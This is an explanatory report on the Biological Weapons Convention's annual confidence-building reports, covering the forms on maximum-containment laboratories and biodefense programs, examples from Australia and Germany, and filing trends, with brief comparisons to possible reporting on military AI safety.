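# Biological Weapons Convention declarations on biodefense programs and maximum-containment laboratories, and what they suggest for reporting on military AI safety

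## The treaty, the dual-use problem and the purpose of the annual reports

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans weapons made from living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or from toxins, the poisons that organisms produce. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons. The BWC now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

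These states have also agreed to send one another a report every year on their highest-security laboratories, their biodefense programs (state research meant to protect people, animals or plants from biological weapons) and several related matters. Diplomats call this system the confidence-building measures, or CBMs. Nobody verifies the reports, and states accepted this for reasons that stem from how the treaty defines what it bans.

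### A ban that turns on purpose

Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The article does not list forbidden organisms or set numerical limits on quantities. Nor does it explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. The parties did not put on record until 1996 that the ban covers use under all circumstances, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

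The same flask of anthrax bacteria may be lawful or unlawful, depending on why a government keeps it. Quantity is sometimes enough to show a violation, since no vaccine trial needs tonnes of spores. For smaller amounts, the judgment depends on purpose, which an observer cannot determine by looking at the stored bacteria.

A biodefense program may expose animals to airborne anthrax to find out whether a vaccine protects against inhaled spores. Its staff must grow the bacteria, turn them into an aerosol and record how many animals die. The same skills, the same equipment and much of the same data would be useful to a weapons program. "Dual-use" is the usual term for knowledge, equipment or work that can serve both protective and hostile ends. The intentions behind the work can also change without any change in the laboratory. Lentzos describes a "grey zone" between legitimate defense and prohibited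 offense, where governments disagree most about what counts as defense. In 2019 she saw activity there expanding, along with the number and size of biodefense programs.

Biological weapons also cannot be tracked with the kind of accounting on which other arms control depends. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and compare the result with a state's accounts, but bacteria multiply, so a program that has destroyed its stocks can grow new ones from a single vial. In 1968, before negotiators had a draft text, British diplomats told the disarmament conference in Geneva that verification in its normal sense was impossible for biological weapons. A 2019 British paper, which Lentzos quotes, emphasized "transparency, insight and candour" rather than counting fermenters, the vessels in which microbes grow.

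History gives some support to this pessimism. By Lentzos's account, about 25 states are thought to have run offensive programs in the past century, and most of these programs were small and short-lived. Outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended.

### Consultation, complaint and no inspectors

The treaty gives a party that suspects another of breaking it two options. Article V requires the parties to consult and cooperate in solving any problem that arises over the treaty. Article VI allows any party to complain to the UN Security Council, and requires all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.

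At a conference in 1980, the parties agreed on a procedure for Article V that lets any party request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. Cuba used this procedure in 1997, accusing the United States of having spread *Thrips palmi*, a plant-eating insect that had severely damaged potato fields in Matanzas province. Both governments presented their cases, and UNIDIR records that both were satisfied with how the matter was handled, but the meeting did not settle whether the accusation was true. Article V requires the parties to consult, but it does not make anyone responsible for reaching a finding.

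Article VI has a more obvious weakness because complaints go straight to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Under Britain's 1969 draft, the Secretary-General would have investigated alleged attacks and reported to the Council, but the United States and the Soviet Union, who did most of the negotiating, removed this role. Lentzos thinks the veto is probably why no state lodged a complaint over the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which the United States and Britain attributed to a weapons facility.

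Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the BWC has no international organization to implement it. Instead, it has the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a secretariat in Geneva that states set up in 2006 to support their meetings and circulate the CBM reports. The ISU has four staff members, according to its background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons* (2025).

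Governments therefore judge one another with whatever means they have. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson cites a case from February 1991, when President George Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet Union, the United States' main rival, "continues to be in violation" of the convention. A state with fewer satellites and spies could accept or reject that determination, but had little chance of checking it.

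### What a biosafety level measures

The CBM forms single out "maximum-containment" laboratories, which in most countries means biosafety level 4 (BSL-4). The four-level scale comes from an American manual, first issued in 1984 and now in its sixth edition. The manual is advisory, and laboratories are to choose their precautions by assessing the risk of each planned experiment, according to the foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The table follows the plain-language summary in *Biosafety Levels*, from ASPR, the US government's health-preparedness agency.

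| Level | Agents | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard good practice; surfaces that staff can clean easily |
| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | Sinks, eyewash stations, self-closing doors with locks, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | May spread through the air and cause lethal infection | All experiments inside cabinets or sealed enclosures; air flows from corridors into the laboratory |
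| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or therapy | Isolated zone or separate building; sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Everything in the right-hand column is a barrier between a microbe and the people who might catch it. These barriers work equally well whether the scientists are making a vaccine or a weapon, so neither a BSL-4 laboratory nor an excellent safety record is evidence of whether a program is peaceful.

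The absence of a BSL-4 laboratory doesn't prove much either. Laboratories ordinarily handle anthrax, a classic weapons agent, below the top level because there are antibiotics and vaccines for it. For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations to the BWC. Several pointed out that much high-consequence research takes place at levels 2 and 3, where the CBM forms may miss it. The case for reporting BSL-4 sites is more practical. These sites are few and conspicuous, they hold the most feared pathogens, and a foreign government that notices one will wonder what it is for.

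### The bargain of 1986

By the mid-1980s, such doubts had become a serious problem for the treaty. Western governments still had no satisfactory explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and in 1981 the United States had alleged the use of toxins in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Many parties wanted legally binding verification. Others preferred to wait for the chemical weapons treaty, then under negotiation, and copy its system of declarations and on-site inspections. The CBMs were a compromise between the two groups, and UNIDIR describes them as an interim measure.

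The parties agreed to the annual reports in September 1986 at a Review Conference, a meeting held roughly every five years to review the treaty. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) quotes the aim of the exchange, which was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The exchange was also meant to bring about closer cooperation between countries in peaceful biology.

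That aim is modest but sensible. Suppose a government's satellite images show a new building with heavy ventilation beside another country's army base. If that country's annual report lists a laboratory there and describes its work, the government has a possible explanation for the building, which it can compare with what else it knows. If the report doesn't mention the laboratory, the government can raise that specific omission under Article V. In either case, no one has established what happens inside the building.

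The first version of the exchange covered four subjects: high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 states met in the spring of 1987 to work out the details, and set 15 April as the yearly deadline for reports on the previous calendar year. Only in 1991 did the parties add biodefense programs, the activity closest to what Article I prohibits, along with past weapons programs, national legislation and vaccine factories. In 2011 they made small revisions and dropped the form on scientific contacts. Six forms remain, according to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, and each state decides whether to make its report public or share it only with the other parties.

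The treaty does not mention the CBMs. They rest on a consensus decision that the parties "are to implement" them "on the basis of mutual co-operation". Such commitments are usually called "politically binding", meaning that states have agreed to them but they have no force as treaty law. UNIDIR takes this to mean that every party is required to take part, but the parties themselves are split. Shearer and colleagues found substantial support, including among delegations, both for the view that a political commitment still obliges states to file and for the view that filing is voluntary without a legal mandate. Those who see a duty argue that the CBMs have the same standing as other consensus decisions of the Review Conferences, such as those on states' annual financial contributions.

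The 1986 wording supports those who consider the reports mandatory, since "are to implement" expresses an obligation. Later conferences weakened that argument by only urging or calling upon states to report. In practice, a state that files nothing faces no penalty, whether or not the reports are mandatory.

### Exchanging, assessing and verifying

People debating the CBMs often conflate three activities with different requirements. *Exchanging information* means that states describe their own laboratories and programs to each other, which requires only forms and a mailing list. *Assessing compliance* means weighing the available evidence, including intelligence and scientific publications, to decide whether a state is keeping to the treaty. *Verification* adds agreed procedures, such as inspections, that let others test a state's account, with rights of access that do not depend on the suspected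 state's goodwill.

The BWC has a formal system only for exchanging information. Daniel Feakes, the head of the ISU, told the parties in Geneva in August 2025 that the CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and "were not designed to be tools for assessing compliance", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). Three of the six CBM forms have the word "declaration" in their titles, but they differ from declarations under treaties that have verification, which are a legal duty and give inspectors something to check. In everyday use, to "declare" a laboratory under the BWC means only to enter it in a CBM report.

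Few specialists dispute the ISU's position on compliance. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for many years, notes broad agreement in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) that the CBMs lack the detail needed to assess compliance. He adds that some analysts regard confidence-building and verification as separate activities, while many others see them as a continuum, because working out what states should know about each other helps prepare for either.

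The continuum view has some merit, because a report can contribute to an assessment even if nobody designed it for that. Many experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues described the CBMs as one source to be corroborated with others. But states write these reports about themselves, and interviewees doubted that they would volunteer anything incriminating. Interviewees also mentioned omissions with innocent causes, such as a mistranslated term or a ministry that did not know what another ministry was doing. Readers therefore need evidence from outside the system to tell whether a state that submits a complete report on time is violating the treaty, and whether a gap in a report is innocent.

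Reporting on the safety of military AI would put states in a similar position. No agreed international form for such reports exists. If one did, governments would describe how they test, contain and oversee AI in their armed forces, much as they now describe laboratories and defenses against disease. In both fields, protection and capability overlap. A military that explains how it tests a targeting system for errors also reveals something about what the system can do and where it fails, just as an account of vaccine trials shows which pathogens a laboratory can handle. The comparison is limited because biodefense reports are made under a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons, while military AI has no equivalent of Article I to judge a report against.

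## What Form A asks about laboratories and biodefense programs

Form A deals with the facilities that worry foreign governments most. Part 1 covers any laboratory with maximum containment (BSL-4), regardless of owner or purpose, and Part 2 covers biodefense programs at any containment level. A military biodefense institute without BSL-4 space therefore appears only in Part 2, and a BSL-4 laboratory that does no biodefense work appears only in Part 1.

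The other five forms cover unusual outbreaks of disease (B), policy on publishing research (C), legislation (E), past offensive and defensive programs (F) and factories that make human vaccines (G), according to UNODA's *How to submit*.

### How the form grew

Part 1 of Form A began in 1987 as Form 1. In 1991, the parties renamed the form, added biodefense as Part 2, and introduced a cover page with boxes for states with nothing to report, according to Shearer and colleagues.

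The parties last changed the forms at the 2011 Review Conference. Germany, Norway and Switzerland had held three workshops on the forms in 2009 and 2010, continued the discussion by email with more than 70 experts, and submitted a full set of amendments to the conference. The British scholars Pearson and Sims, in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, count about thirteen amendments that the parties accepted and twenty-four that they rejected. (BTWC is another abbreviation for the BWC.) In Form A, the parties updated the criteria for maximum-containment laboratories and added a question for states that have none. They rejected most of the proposed changes to the biodefense part, so its questions are still largely those of 1991.

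The table summarizes the current version, as it appears in UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*.

| Section | Who completes it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (i) | A state with a maximum-containment laboratory, once for each facility | Name; responsible organization or company; address; sources of money, including any from the defense ministry; number and size of maximum-containment units; activities and types of microbe or toxin |
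| Part 1 (ii) | A state that lists no BSL-4 facility | Whether the highest level in use is BSL-3 or BSL-2 |
| Part 2 (i) | Every state | Whether it has a biodefense research and development program, yes or no |
| Part 2 (ii) | A state that answers yes | Aims and main research; total funding and its source; the share that goes to contractors and other outside facilities, and what they do with it; an organization chart |
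| Part 2 (iii) | The same state, once for each facility heavily involved in the program | Location; floor area at BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4; numbers and types of staff; funding for research, development and testing; publication policy and the past year's papers; the biodefense work itself, including agents and outdoor aerosol studies |

### Part 1: laboratories with maximum containment

Under Part 1, a state should list every facility with a laboratory that meets the criteria for maximum containment in the latest biosafety manual of the World Health Organization (WHO), the corresponding manual of the World Organisation for Animal Health, or equivalent international guidelines. There is no minimum size, and private laboratories count. Facilities outside the state's territory also count if they are under its "jurisdiction or control anywhere", which would include a laboratory that its army runs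 at a base abroad. A foreign laboratory that the state only helps fund would not count unless the funding gives it control.

Australia's entries for 2011 show how much a government can disclose in answering the six questions. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) includes a slightly adapted version of them as a model for other governments. Australia listed four sites with about 890 square meters of maximum-containment space in total. Well over half was at the Australian Animal Health Laboratory in Geelong, which diagnoses foreign and emerging diseases in livestock and wildlife. The other three sites were public health laboratories in Melbourne, Brisbane and Sydney.

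The Brisbane entry is the most informative. It listed Hendra virus (which infects horses and sometimes people) and the SARS coronavirus as the laboratory's only pathogens requiring top-level containment. It also described a plan to bring in materials, some of them possibly live, for diagnosing Ebola, Marburg, Lassa and several other viruses. A foreign intelligence service that later learned of Ebola virus arriving in Brisbane would already have had an innocent explanation in its files. The parties designed the exchange to prevent the kind of doubt such news could raise, and here the form seems to have worked well.

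Even careful entries can omit information. Form A includes a question about whether the defense ministry funds any of the work. Australia answered no in three of its entries, but in the Geelong entry it named several civilian funders without saying whether the ministry also contributed. Nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate, and a diplomat could have clarified the matter with a phone call.

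The form's instructions create a larger gap. If a facility with maximum-containment units takes part in the national biodefense program, the state gives only its name in Part 1 and refers readers to the entry in Part 2. But Part 2 covers only the biodefense portion of a shared facility. If a site had two BSL-4 units, one for the army and one for civilian vaccine research, a state following the instructions literally would describe the army's unit in Part 2 and leave out the civilian unit. A conscientious official would probably describe both. The three sponsors of the 2011 amendments tried to revise the instruction on shared facilities, but the conference rejected that too.

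The questions are also narrower than the aim that the parties set for Part 1. The opening text lists data on both high-security laboratories and centers that "specialize in permitted biological activities directly related to the Convention". The second category could include much work below BSL-4, but the detailed instructions cover only maximum-containment laboratories, and the form has no space for the rest. UNODA's guide confirms that the strict requirement is to report BSL-4 or equivalent laboratories. The guide, which has no formal status, suggests that states without one, or those that don't use the international scale, describe the laboratories that handle their most dangerous pathogens.

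A state with no BSL-4 facility answers Part 1 (ii), a question added in 2011, by saying whether it has BSL-3 laboratories and, if not, whether it has BSL-2 laboratories. It need not say how many it has, where they are or what they do. New Zealand, the guide's example, answered yes to BSL-3 and used the space for optional remarks to describe a "BSL3+" laboratory near Wellington, which does diagnostic work for the agriculture and health ministries. A state with a BSL-4 facility skips this question, so its BSL-3 laboratories do not appear in Part 1.

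### Part 2: biodefense programs and their facilities

Part 2 opens with a yes-or-no question about whether the state has any national program of biodefense research and development, with no minimum budget. The work covered includes vaccines, diagnosis, treatment, protective equipment, decontamination and toxins. It also includes the study of what makes a pathogen virulent and aerobiology (the study of how microbes behave in air), both of which would interest a weapons designer as much as a doctor. A state with no program should file a null report, which states explicitly that it has none.

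The form does not define "biological defence", and governments disagree about whether it covers civilian programs. When the parties wrote Part 2 in 1991, they understood biodefense to be solely military, according to the paper in which Germany, Norway and Switzerland explained their amendments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, states also began civilian programs, and some reported them. The three governments proposed adding "civil and military" to the heading to settle the matter. The conference refused, which Pearson and Sims especially regret because this amendment would have removed any doubt about which programs to report.

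The refusal is hard to justify. Part 2 is meant to explain work that outsiders might mistake for a weapons program, and a health ministry that grows anthrax needs to explain its work as much as an army does. In its advice on Form F, UNODA's guide treats any state-funded work to protect against biological weapons as part of a defensive program, whichever ministry pays. But a government that prefers the 1991 understanding can leave out its civilian work and still claim that its report is complete.

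The threshold for individual facilities is also loose. A state completes Part 2 (iii) for each site, public or private, that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the program. The form does not define "substantial", and the threshold depends on how much of the facility's resources go to the program, rather than how much of the program's work the facility does. A specialized institute that spent its entire €5 million budget on biodefense would need its own entry, with its address, floor area and staff. A large university with a budget of €1 billion could do the same amount of biodefense work under a €5 million contract, but the contract would be half a percent of its resources, so the money would appear only in the program's total for outside contractors.

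The opening text of Part 2 instead refers to government facilities where the program "is concentrated", which suggests that a site should count if it does a large part of the program's work. A state that followed this text might list a big multipurpose laboratory that the later instruction would let it omit.

### Germany's report on 2011

UNODA's guide also includes an adapted version of the biodefense section of Germany's report covering 2011. The figures are old, but states still answer the same questions. Three German ministries reported biodefense work.

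| Ministry | Funding in 2011 | Share spent through contractors | Facilities with their own entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | About €9.13 million | About 13% | 4 |
| Health | About €5.9 million | Under 1% | 1 |
| Interior | Probably €5,179 | 100% | None |

The interior ministry's figure is uncertain because the report gives it as "5.179 €". Germans use a point to separate thousands, so this should mean a little over five thousand euros, which is plausible for the two workshops the ministry paid for. But the health ministry's entry in the same report uses a point as a decimal mark. A reader who assumed that the word "million" was missing would overstate the program's funding by a third. The form does not prescribe a currency or a number format, and no one at the ISU has the job of checking.

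Most of the other figures can be checked against each other, and they are consistent. The defense ministry reported that €7.95 million of its funding went to the armed forces' own institutions. That leaves €1.18 million, or 13 percent, which matches the share it reported for contractors. The health ministry's funding, all for one center at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, was almost 40 percent of the declared total. If Germany had followed the military-only reading of Part 2, it would have declared about €9 million instead of €15 million.

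The guide prints one facility entry in full, for the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, the armed forces' center for medical biodefense. In 2011 it had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and four contractors. Twenty-one were scientists and 38 were technicians. Its budget was about €5 million, of which 40 percent went to research, 25 percent each to development and testing, and 10 percent to training. It had 1,258 square meters of laboratory space at BSL-2, 67 at BSL-3 and none at BSL-4.

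The entry describes the institute's work as mainly detecting, identifying and typing dangerous microbes. It lists the groups of microbes that include the causes of anthrax, plague, tularemia, smallpox and Ebola. The institute also built genetic databases for tracing the source of a pathogen, made test kits and studied immune responses. Germany added that it had conducted no outdoor studies of biological aerosols, and listed the year's papers, including one on anthrax strains from Bulgaria and another on a camel in Bahrain with glanders, a bacterial disease that mostly affects horses.

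A foreign analyst can compare the address and coordinates with satellite images, use the listed papers to check whether the scientists really work on the subjects the entry describes, and search the authors' names for other publications. The figures also provide a baseline. If a later report gave the BSL-3 area as 700 square meters instead of 67, the analyst could ask specifically about the increase. The flat statement about outdoor aerosol studies can likewise be compared with later evidence. A weapons program would need to release microbes in the open air, and if evidence of such a test came to light, Germany could not blame the omission on a vague form.

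The German institute worked on filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg, which normally require BSL-4. Yet it had no BSL-4 space, and its entry limits the program to organisms in the lower three of WHO's four risk groups. The explanation is probably harmless, because laboratories can develop a test for Ebola with killed virus or copied fragments of its genes, the kinds of material that Australia mentioned in its Brisbane entry. But nothing in the German entry confirms this, and the form has no question about the state or quantity of the agents a laboratory keeps.

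The entry also contains only what Germany chose to include. Half the institute's money went to development and testing. The test kits probably account for much of that, but the form does not require a breakdown by project. The institute's publication policy mentions reports to the defense ministry as well as journal articles, but the list of papers covers only what is public, so an analyst cannot tell how much work stayed in the unpublished reports. Above all, a government hiding a weapons program could file an entry that looked exactly like this one and run the program somewhere else, though there is no reason to suspect Germany of doing so.

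### "Nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare"

The cover page, Form 0, saves states from completing forms that don't apply to them. It lists each form with two boxes. "Nothing to declare" means the state has nothing of that kind to report. "Nothing new to declare" means its last entry still holds, and the state adds the year of that entry. Officials who enter information on a form leave both of its boxes empty. In its guide, UNODA also asks officials who tick a box to write the phrase on the form itself and not "just leave it blank", because a blank page could mean either that the state has nothing to report or that nobody has completed the form yet.

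A tick removes that doubt but leaves others. "Nothing to declare" beside the biodefense program might mean that officials asked every ministry and found no program, that they asked only the defense ministry, or that they found a civilian program and decided it didn't count. The cover page has no space for states to say whom they consulted or how they interpreted the question.

The cover page also has only one row for Part 1, although Part 1 has contained two separate questions since 2011. A state with no BSL-4 laboratory may tick "nothing to declare" in good faith and overlook Part 1 (ii), the question about its highest biosafety level. Readers then learn that the state has no BSL-4 laboratory, but not whether it has any at BSL-3. Almost any country with a public health laboratory has something to enter in Part 1 (ii), so few states should now tick the box.

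"Nothing new to declare" works reasonably well for a list of laws or a description of a program that ended in the 1950s, but it makes little sense for a biodefense facility, where the form covers annual funding, current staff numbers and papers from the past twelve months. Taken literally, a tick means that the budget and staff stayed exactly the same and the scientists published nothing new. More likely, an official decided that the changes were too small to report. A reader then has to find the earlier report and guess which of its figures are still right. The column for the year of the last entry, also added in 2011, shows which report to check, whereas readers previously had to search backward through the old ones.

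### Biosafety level as a stand-in for relevance to weapons

Part 1 uses a safety category to identify the laboratories that matter for a disarmament treaty. Several of the viruses that need BSL-4 have also interested weapons programs, but laboratories at that level often do work with little relevance to weapons, and research that is relevant can often be done at lower containment.

The German and Australian entries show that Form A's two tests, containment level and biodefense work, can capture different laboratories. The German army's institute in Munich studies pathogens and toxins that, it says, "could potentially be misused as biological weapons". In 2011, 95 percent of its laboratory space was at BSL-2, so without Part 2 Germany could have left it out of Form A. Australia's veterinary laboratory in Geelong, which most people would find far less worrying, had to appear because it was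 built for maximum containment. Some sites meet both tests. According to a country profile by the US National Academies, Britain's report on 2010 listed the defense ministry's laboratory at Porton Down among eight BSL-4 sites. Many of the others could be civilian, so the level alone tells a reader little about a site's purpose.

Part 2 corrects for this only where a government declares a biodefense program and counts the work as part of it. Much relevant research is neither done at BSL-4 nor part of a declared biodefense program. A university group might study how flu viruses become more transmissible, or a company might develop a way to deliver vaccines as an inhaled mist, at BSL-2 or BSL-3 and without any biodefense money. Neither project would appear in Form A. The form explicitly asks about companies with BSL-4 units and private sites heavily involved in biodefense, but few private laboratories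 meet either test. A company would appear in Form G only if it made a vaccine that the government had licensed for human use.

Size is another weak indicator. Floor area and staff numbers made sense when a weapons program was expected to need large fermenters and buildings. Several experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues argued that modern biotechnology lets small teams do work that once required producing dangerous pathogens in bulk, so these figures no longer reliably identify the sites that matter. The argument is convincing for research but less so for a military arsenal, which would still need production on some scale, so a sudden jump in floor area would still be worth noticing.

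BSL-4 is still a practical threshold because such sites are few and officials can usually establish whether a laboratory meets the WHO criteria without judging anyone's intentions. Asking for every BSL-3 laboratory would overwhelm states with large research sectors, and a BSL-2 threshold would be unworkable because that level covers a vast amount of routine work. A threshold of "relevant to biological weapons" would be closer to the treaty's purpose, but every government would apply it differently, and few would want to describe their own laboratories that way.

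A better option, favored by some interviewees, is to ask states for short descriptions of their important research programs at any containment level. A government could describe its work on anthrax or on the airborne spread of viruses without listing every room where it happens. These descriptions would tell readers more than floor plans do. But they would also give states more discretion about what to include, and the trouble over the word "substantial" shows how they can use that discretion. The most workable arrangement would probably keep BSL-4 as a fixed minimum and add the program descriptions.

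### Accidents, inspections and safety performance

Form A has no questions about accidents, such as infected staff, failed equipment, missing samples or escaped microbes, or about who inspects a laboratory, how often, and with what result. A state reports that a laboratory is BSL-4, which is the standard it should meet, but does not have to report whether the laboratory met that standard over the past year. The only clues come from states that volunteer them. Australia, for example, mentioned that the Brisbane laboratory had replaced its sealed safety cabinets in 2011 and that regulators had recertified it. Most readers would find that reassuring, but they could not conclude anything about another country's laboratory if its declaration had no such remark.

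Form E, one of two other forms that touch on safety, asks whether a state has laws, regulations or other measures on biosafety and biosecurity (protection against theft and misuse), and whether it has amended them in the past year. The row for this question was one of the few additions made in 2011. States answer yes or no. They are supposed to provide the text of their laws on request, but the form does not ask what the laws require or whether anyone enforces them. According to a working paper that the United Nations later issued, Canada had proposed in December 2010 that each state submit a detailed description of its legislation, including its oversight of human, animal and plant pathogens.

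Form B, on unusual outbreaks, can bring an accident to light if people or animals fall ill. Its instructions describe outbreaks near laboratories listed in Form A as particularly important to report. Britain used the form to report an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, in Surrey in the summer of 2007. Its entry, which UNODA's guide reproduces, gave "laboratory escape" as the suspected source and counted 238 animals on eight premises. The entry was candid, but farmers and journalists could hardly have missed the outbreak. An accident that harms nobody outside the laboratory, such as a torn glove or a leaking pipe found in time, leaves no outbreak to report, although safety specialists learn a great deal from such near misses.

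Governments do collect this information at home. Canada's regulator inspects licensed laboratories, reviews their documents and monitors notifications of incidents and exposures, according to a Government of Canada overview of its work. Adding yearly totals of inspections and reported incidents to its entry would take such a country little work. The numbers would need careful reading, since a country with honest reporting may show more incidents than one where staff hide them, and states might fear that critics would use the numbers against them. But the omission matters to anyone who wants to use Form A as a model for reports on military AI safety, because those reports would have to cover testing, failures and oversight, and Form A has no questions on those subjects.

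## Who files, who publishes and who reads the reports

The forms can reduce suspicion only if one government fills them in and another reads the answers. The ISU keeps good statistics on filing, which show that the record was poor for three decades but has improved markedly since 2017. There is much less evidence about who reads the reports, and it suggests few officials look closely at those from other countries.

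### The filing record since 1987

The first reports arrived in 1987, but no more than half the parties filed in any year before 2021, according to Shearer and colleagues. The parties had recognized the problem by 1996, when their Review Conference noted that participation was "not universal" and that some states had "technical difficulties". The 2016 conference still described an "urgent need" to bring more states in.

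CBW Events describes a minor peak in the number of reports in 2016, when that conference drew attention to the subject, followed by a small dip and a steady rise since. According to BWPP (2023), a civil-society project that covers BWC meetings, the ISU announced the hundredth report of 2023 on 30 November, the first time a year's total had reached 100. The table compares recent totals with the number of parties.

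| Year | Reports filed | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 104 to 106 | 185 | 56–57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, up to mid-August | 102 | 189 | 54% |

Even in 2024, then a record year for submissions, about four in ten parties filed nothing. Sources differ slightly on the number of parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts it at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while CBW Events and the UN put it at 189. The difference changes the share of parties that file by less than half a percentage point.

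By mid-August 2025, the ISU had received 14 more reports than at the same point in 2024, and its head, Feakes, told the parties that he expected another record total. Most of the recent statistics come from his briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

The two totals for 2023 differ partly because some states file twice. Shearer and colleagues count 104 reports, leaving out second versions of the same report. Belgium and the United States each filed a public version and a restricted one, Canada filed in English and French, and Tajikistan filed in English and Russian. Adding those four back gives 108, but CBW Events reports 106, so duplicates cannot be the whole explanation. Late reports may also contribute. UNODA tells states they can file at any time after the deadline if they must, and CBW Events was writing in August 2025, well after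 Shearer and colleagues made their count. The gap hardly matters for 2023, but the 2024 total may also include duplicates. If four of the 113 reports are second versions, the share of parties that filed was closer to 58 percent.

A more serious weakness is that the totals count every report equally. No rule sets a minimum for what a report must contain, and Japan has promoted a "step-by-step" approach in which a newcomer files the forms it can manage and adds the others in later years. BWPP gives the example of a state that begins with only the summary of its legislation in Form E. This is a sensible way to get a small ministry started. But such a report contains no information about laboratories, and it counts as much as Germany's, which includes funding figures and floor areas.

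Regular filers are also still a minority. By August 2025, 63 parties, a third of the membership, had filed in each of the previous six reporting years, and 35 had never filed. The other 91 file in some years and skip others, or have only just begun. When a party skips years, analysts lose the year-to-year comparisons that would show, for example, a laboratory's sudden expansion. Regular filing is not evidence of accuracy, however. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since 1987, but the participation statistics record only whether a party filed, not what its reports contained.

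### Why more states now file

The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, or from about a third of the membership to under a fifth. One state filed for the first time in 2020, compared with nine in the first seven and a half months of 2025. Sixty-seven states met the 15 April deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020.

The ISU gives much of the credit to outreach. Between 2022 and August 2025 it held 55 training events on the CBMs, for 1,888 people from 145 parties and one state outside the treaty. Experts from 22 parties helped by explaining how their governments prepare their reports. The ISU also opened a rebuilt filing website in March 2024, although most states still send their reports by email.

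Training probably helped, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how much. The ISU trains states that ask for it, and a government that asks may already intend to file. The rise also began several years before 2022, and the total had passed half the membership before the ISU held any of those 55 events. Feakes himself mentioned growing interest among states as another cause.

The best argument for training is that the first report is the hardest, so helping a state file one may lead to many more. Shearer and colleagues found that 88 of the 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier took part in at least half of the years that followed. Without the early adopters that had filed consistently from the start, the figure was 54 out of 90, or 60 percent. Newcomers may be less persistent, since many of them needed more help and persuasion to begin. Voluntary contributions also pay for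 most of the help, and Feakes warned that the gains could be lost if the money stopped.

### Whether filing is an obligation

In August 2025 the parties again disputed whether a political commitment obliges them to file, with "much restating of previous positions", according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Several speakers supported ending the argument by making the reports mandatory.

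Bhutan told the same meeting that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not a lack of political will, and other delegations agreed. If that is right, a legal duty would do little for the smallest states, because it would not give their officials more time. But it might help officials get information from other ministries, because they could cite a treaty obligation when they asked. National contact points, who handle BWC matters at home, have told the ISU that they often lack the authority to demand such information.

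A legal duty could also affect what states include. Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed argued that states share only what they want to because no legal mandate requires more. Yet multiple interviewees insisted that any binding duty should come with verification, which would make the duty much harder to negotiate.

The declarations' legal status probably affects participation less than the long debate over it suggests. Since 2017, the share of parties that file has risen from under half to around 60 percent, although the legal status has not changed. A legal duty might make more difference to the states that still file nothing, but they have told the ISU little about their reasons.

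### The work of compiling a report

The interviews by Shearer and colleagues describe the practical obstacles in detail. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the team held 37 interviews with its 53 experts from 24 countries. Twenty-three interviews were with members of national delegations and 14 with independent experts. The researchers sorted the answers into 73 themes and concentrated on those that came up in at least ten interviews, those that one of the two groups raised much more often than the other, and some that they had judged important in advance. They promised not to attribute remarks to individuals so that diplomats could speak freely.

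This method is good at finding the range of opinions but, as the researchers acknowledge, cannot measure how common each one is. About half of their invitations to delegations went unanswered. Seventeen of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that file regularly and only two were with states that had filed little or nothing, so the account of what stops states from filing comes mostly from people whose governments do file.

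Their description of the work is still convincing. An official compiling a first report has to decide which activities count, find the ministries, institutes and companies responsible for them, and persuade each one to answer. Updating the report in later years takes much less effort. The same few people often write other international reports, including those on UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the WHO's International Health Regulations. Some of the questions overlap, so a well-organized government could reuse its answers, but the official would need to know all of these reporting systems well.

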